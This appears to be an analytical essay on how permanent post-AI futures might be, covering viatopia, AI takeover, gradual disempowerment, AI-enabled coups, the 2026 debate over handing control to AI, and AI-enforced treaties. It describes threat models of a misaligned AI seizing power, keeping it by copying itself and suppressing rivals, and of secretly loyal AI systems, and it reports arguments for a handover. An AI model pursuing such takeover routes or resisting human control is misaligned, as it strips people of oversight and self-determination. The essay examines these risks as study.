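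MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as a state of society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible version. He prefers this aim to designing a utopia because past utopias have often looked appalling to later generations. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since superintelligence will create many at once and people will need some way to choose between them. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very little catastrophic risk, many options left open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements.

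A viatopia is a waystation, so it can end, but people must still be able to reach a good future from whatever follows. If society passes through ten successive arrangements and each has a 95% chance of keeping a good future within reach, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. MacAskill compares a viatopia to a teenager's education, which keeps options open. That works for some years, but a person who puts off choosing a career until 60 will have lost most of those options.

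In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines the leading country in AI calling a global convention with one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate it. In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts objects that this could be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then a year, then longer.

A renewal date does not settle which of them is right. West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional constitution until the country reunified, and it is still Germany's constitution. If a temporary constitution has a 98% chance of passing each yearly renewal unchanged, the original text has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the chance at each renewal is 99.9%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 90%.

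*Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects instead that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. It argues that markets will still allocate goods efficiently in the far future and that democracies will still be able to correct their mistakes, so people should adapt these institutions instead of inventing new ones. This claim also covers a very long horizon, but it doesn't require any particular democracy to last. In Klimm's model, for example, individual democracies fall but others keep replacing them. Democracy can last in this way only if people can restore it after it fails, and an AI-run autocracy might prevent them from doing so.

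### Why an AI takeover might be permanent

The introduction to MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (Forethought, 2025) groups a takeover by misaligned AI with human extinction, as futures of roughly zero value. This grouping assumes that any people who survive the takeover practically never regain control.

The usual reason for assuming that people would practically never regain control is that the advantages that let an AI take power would also help it keep power. It could copy itself, watch for rebellion and stop people from building a rival. But "practically never" is too vague to show how long AI rule would last. If people had a 0.1% chance of regaining control each year, AI rule would last 1,000 years on average and would almost certainly end within 10,000 years. That would be a disaster for about 40 generations, but not a permanent one. For AI rule to have a 90% chance of lasting a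 million years, the yearly chance of people regaining control could be no more than about one in ten million.

AI rulers might drift or fall, as human rulers do. That would not necessarily help people, because another AI could take over, much as one Chinese dynasty followed another. Suppose AI regimes have a 1% chance of falling each year, and one fall in 1,000 returns power to humans. Each regime would then last 100 years on average, but AI rule would last 100,000 years. If humans also had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, they would have only about a 1% chance of regaining control before going extinct.

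Drift in an AI's values complicates the argument more than collapse does. Someone who thinks that no AI could keep its designers' values for 1,000 years should also doubt that a misaligned AI could keep its own. But an AI could permanently exclude humans from power without having a fixed goal. Its goals could be quite different in the years 3000 and 4000, as long as they never led it to give power back. Drift could also make the AI kinder to people for a time, but if it later became hostile enough to kill them, no further drift could undo that.

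*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have from how likely any loss of it is to be permanent. The word "takeover" blurs this distinction. People could have almost no influence for 50 years and still have a good chance of recovering it. They could also keep considerable influence for now but lose the means to recover from a later loss. The paper defines people who survive as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it.

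### Losing influence gradually

People could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Voters and consumers steer them deliberately. They also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so those in charge have a reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

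If AI did work more cheaply than people, companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that did not. Families and employers would see less point in paying for training, which would make human workers even less competitive. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. For example, a company that grew rich by replacing its workers could spend some of that money opposing laws that protect workers.

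Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment could look like success for a long time. If the economy grew by 20% a year and people's incomes by 3%, people would be over four times as rich after 50 years, but their share of all income would have fallen from 100% to about 0.05%.

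The paper calls the loss both "effectively irreversible" and "permanent". These mean nearly the same thing over a century, but may not over a million years. If, for example, people's chance of winning back their influence starts at 5% a year and halves every ten years, there is a 49% chance that they never succeed. Adding a constant 0.01% a year only lowers the chance that they are still without influence after a century from 49% to 48%, but it makes it almost certain that they will win it back within 100,000 years.

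Kulveit and colleagues expect no recovery mainly because even the cruellest past regimes needed people, and so collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that ran on AI would not have that weakness. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work would not have lasted, but once AI does the work, such a culture could spread.

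*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another route. Institutions treat human judgement as a slow and costly step and remove it, people get out of practice at governing, and eventually they can't challenge the AI's decisions. The early steps are plausible, but the last is a much stronger claim. People who have forgotten how to run a power grid can learn again if they have time and access to the grid. The loss is permanent only if something keeps preventing them from learning.

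One reply is that politics would correct the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes organising AI agents into entities called A-corps, answers the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment will be political.

That may be right for the next ten years but wrong for the next hundred, because voters need to act while the state still depends on them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments must pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. It compares a state that depends on AI revenue to one that depends on oil. The comparison better supports the worry that citizens will lose influence than the worry that they will become poor. The paper says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and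 Oman live in abject poverty, but this is hardly true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on citizens while giving them little say. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one.

Markets could also reduce the loss if most people owned shares in AI companies. This would protect their incomes better than their influence, because someone with a small stake in an index fund has very little say in what the companies do.

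Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the pessimists have already misjudged the pace. In a Harvard lecture in October, he said that people who had expected humans to lose their place would have predicted far more unemployment from AI as capable as today's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This is a reason to expect the change to take longer, which would give politics more time, but it is weak evidence about where the change ends. Ball accepted that he could be wrong if AI-run companies start to beat those run by people.

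### Dictatorship for decades or for good

The people who lose influence might lose it to another person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a country has always required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them. They worry about AI systems openly loyal to a head of state, systems secretly loyal to whoever built them, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that power could also concentrate gradually, without a coup. She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI as one safeguard.

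The case for such safeguards doesn't depend on a world dictatorship lasting forever. Suppose one has a constant yearly chance of falling and lasts 30 years on average. Someone with 40 years left to live would expect to spend about 22 of them under it. If it were permanent, they would spend all 40, which is less than twice as long.

For someone who also counts future generations, the chance that the dictatorship is permanent matters most. If there is a 99% chance that it lasts about 30 years and a 1% chance that it lasts a million, its expected length is about 10,000 years, and 99.7% of that comes from the 1% case. Caplan's 5% chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years adds at least 50 years of expected dictatorship, while a 50% chance of one that lasts 40 years adds 20.

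Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. That comparison depends largely on the totalitarianism lasting forever. A dictatorship that lasted 40 years could murder millions of people and still leave survivors who would go on to live in freedom.

The two kinds of harm also call for somewhat different precautions. Preventing the coup would prevent both. If that failed, limits on how the new government could treat prisoners would help them immediately, even if the regime lasted. Keeping some soldiers human, or leaving some countries independent, might do little for the first prisoners but make the regime much more likely to fall eventually.

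In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill points out that a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about how to use it, so a dictatorship need not settle the future at once. He doesn't expect this to go well, because dictators never have to listen to opposing arguments, and the people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

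### Whether people should stay in charge

In November 2026, AI executives and writers argued over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Much of the argument mixed claims about the next few years with claims about all time.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of the Harvard lecture published on 18 November, is named for a belief Ball attributes to much of the AI industry, that machines will inevitably replace humans as the force that directs society. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), published a week earlier, describes similar views among AI developers in San Francisco. One told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Teslo also discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first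 satisfied that it was fully aligned.

It is hard to know how common support for a handover is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn some life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge of many other decisions, even if they decide less well than AI would. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026),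 in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society, which he opposes, from one that completes a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Williams doubts the denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

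"Keep humans in charge" is fairly specific as a claim about this decade. People must be able to inspect AI systems, overrule them and shut them down, and outsiders can check whether people still have those abilities. Constantin (2026) reports a proposal of this kind in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. If each step had a 1% chance of ending human control, the chance that people were still in control after 20 steps would be about 82%.

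Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also clearer over ten years than over a hundred. If people handed AI 3% of their remaining decisions each year, it would make 26% of all decisions after a decade and 95% after a century, without anyone having voted for it to govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. People might still sign every law by then, but it would be debatable whether they were in charge.

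"Keep humans in charge", as a claim about all time, could mean that people should never hand over control or that they never will. The first is a moral claim, and only the second depends on how stable human control is. If people had a 2% chance each year of losing or giving away control for good, they would have an 82% chance of keeping it for ten years, 13% for a century and practically none for a thousand years.

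Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but thinks the proposed alternatives would be either worse or "severely unstable". Boaz Barak, for example, hopes that aligned AIs can stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep the misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose. The only better plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence. That plan also has a time horizon, because people would have to keep to it for as long as anyone was able to build superintelligence.

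The stability of human control matters even to someone who favours an eventual handover. Suppose a handover today has an 80% chance of going well, and ten more years of research would raise that to 95%. If people have a 1% chance each year of losing control to something worse in the meantime, waiting is better, with an 86% chance of a good outcome. If the yearly chance is 2%, waiting is slightly worse, at 78%. Two people who agree about the ideal future and the difficulty of alignment could therefore disagree about whether to keep humans in charge for the next ten years, because they estimate this yearly risk differently.

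Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", but a majority could in principle vote to hand control to AI permanently. Those voters would be deciding for themselves and for people born later, who could not reverse the decision.

### An AI-enforced treaty at three horizons

MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that two countries could use AGI to enforce a treaty. They would build all their military and police AIs to obey it, and each would inspect the other's systems to check that they do. This would require much better ways to read an AI's goals than exist today. He thinks both sides might want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the damage from war and economic conflict.

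Suppose the treaty bans attacks, fixes the border and protects the citizens of both countries, and the AIs enforce it perfectly and never drift. It eliminates what would otherwise be a 1% chance of war each year. But each year there is a 0.1% chance that events make one of its terms seriously harmful, and nobody can change that term. For example, the treaty might define citizens as biological humans, which would leave digital people unprotected if the countries were later full of them.

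| Time horizon | Chance of at least one war without the treaty | Chance that a term has become harmful | Expected time under a harmful term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1% | 18 days |
| 100 years | 63% | 10% | 5 years |
| 1 million years | practically certain | practically certain | 999,000 years |

Over ten years the treaty is a safeguard, and almost anyone who feared a war would sign it. Over a century it probably still is, if the war would be a major one, but the case is less clear. If countries end at the rate Arbesman's empires did, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the two will no longer exist by then, and the AIs could be enforcing a border that nobody remembers wanting. Over a million years, the harmful term lasts for nearly the whole period, and the treaty becomes the kind of lock-in that the long reflection is supposed to prevent.

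The countries could let either side end the treaty every 20 years. A harmful term would then last only until one of them refused to renew, but they would lose some of the protection. If the treaty had a 5% chance of lapsing at each renewal, it would have an 81% chance of covering the first century and practically no chance of covering a million years. A country might also prepare for war as the renewal date approached, so the AIs would have to keep enforcing weapons limits for some years after the treaty ended.
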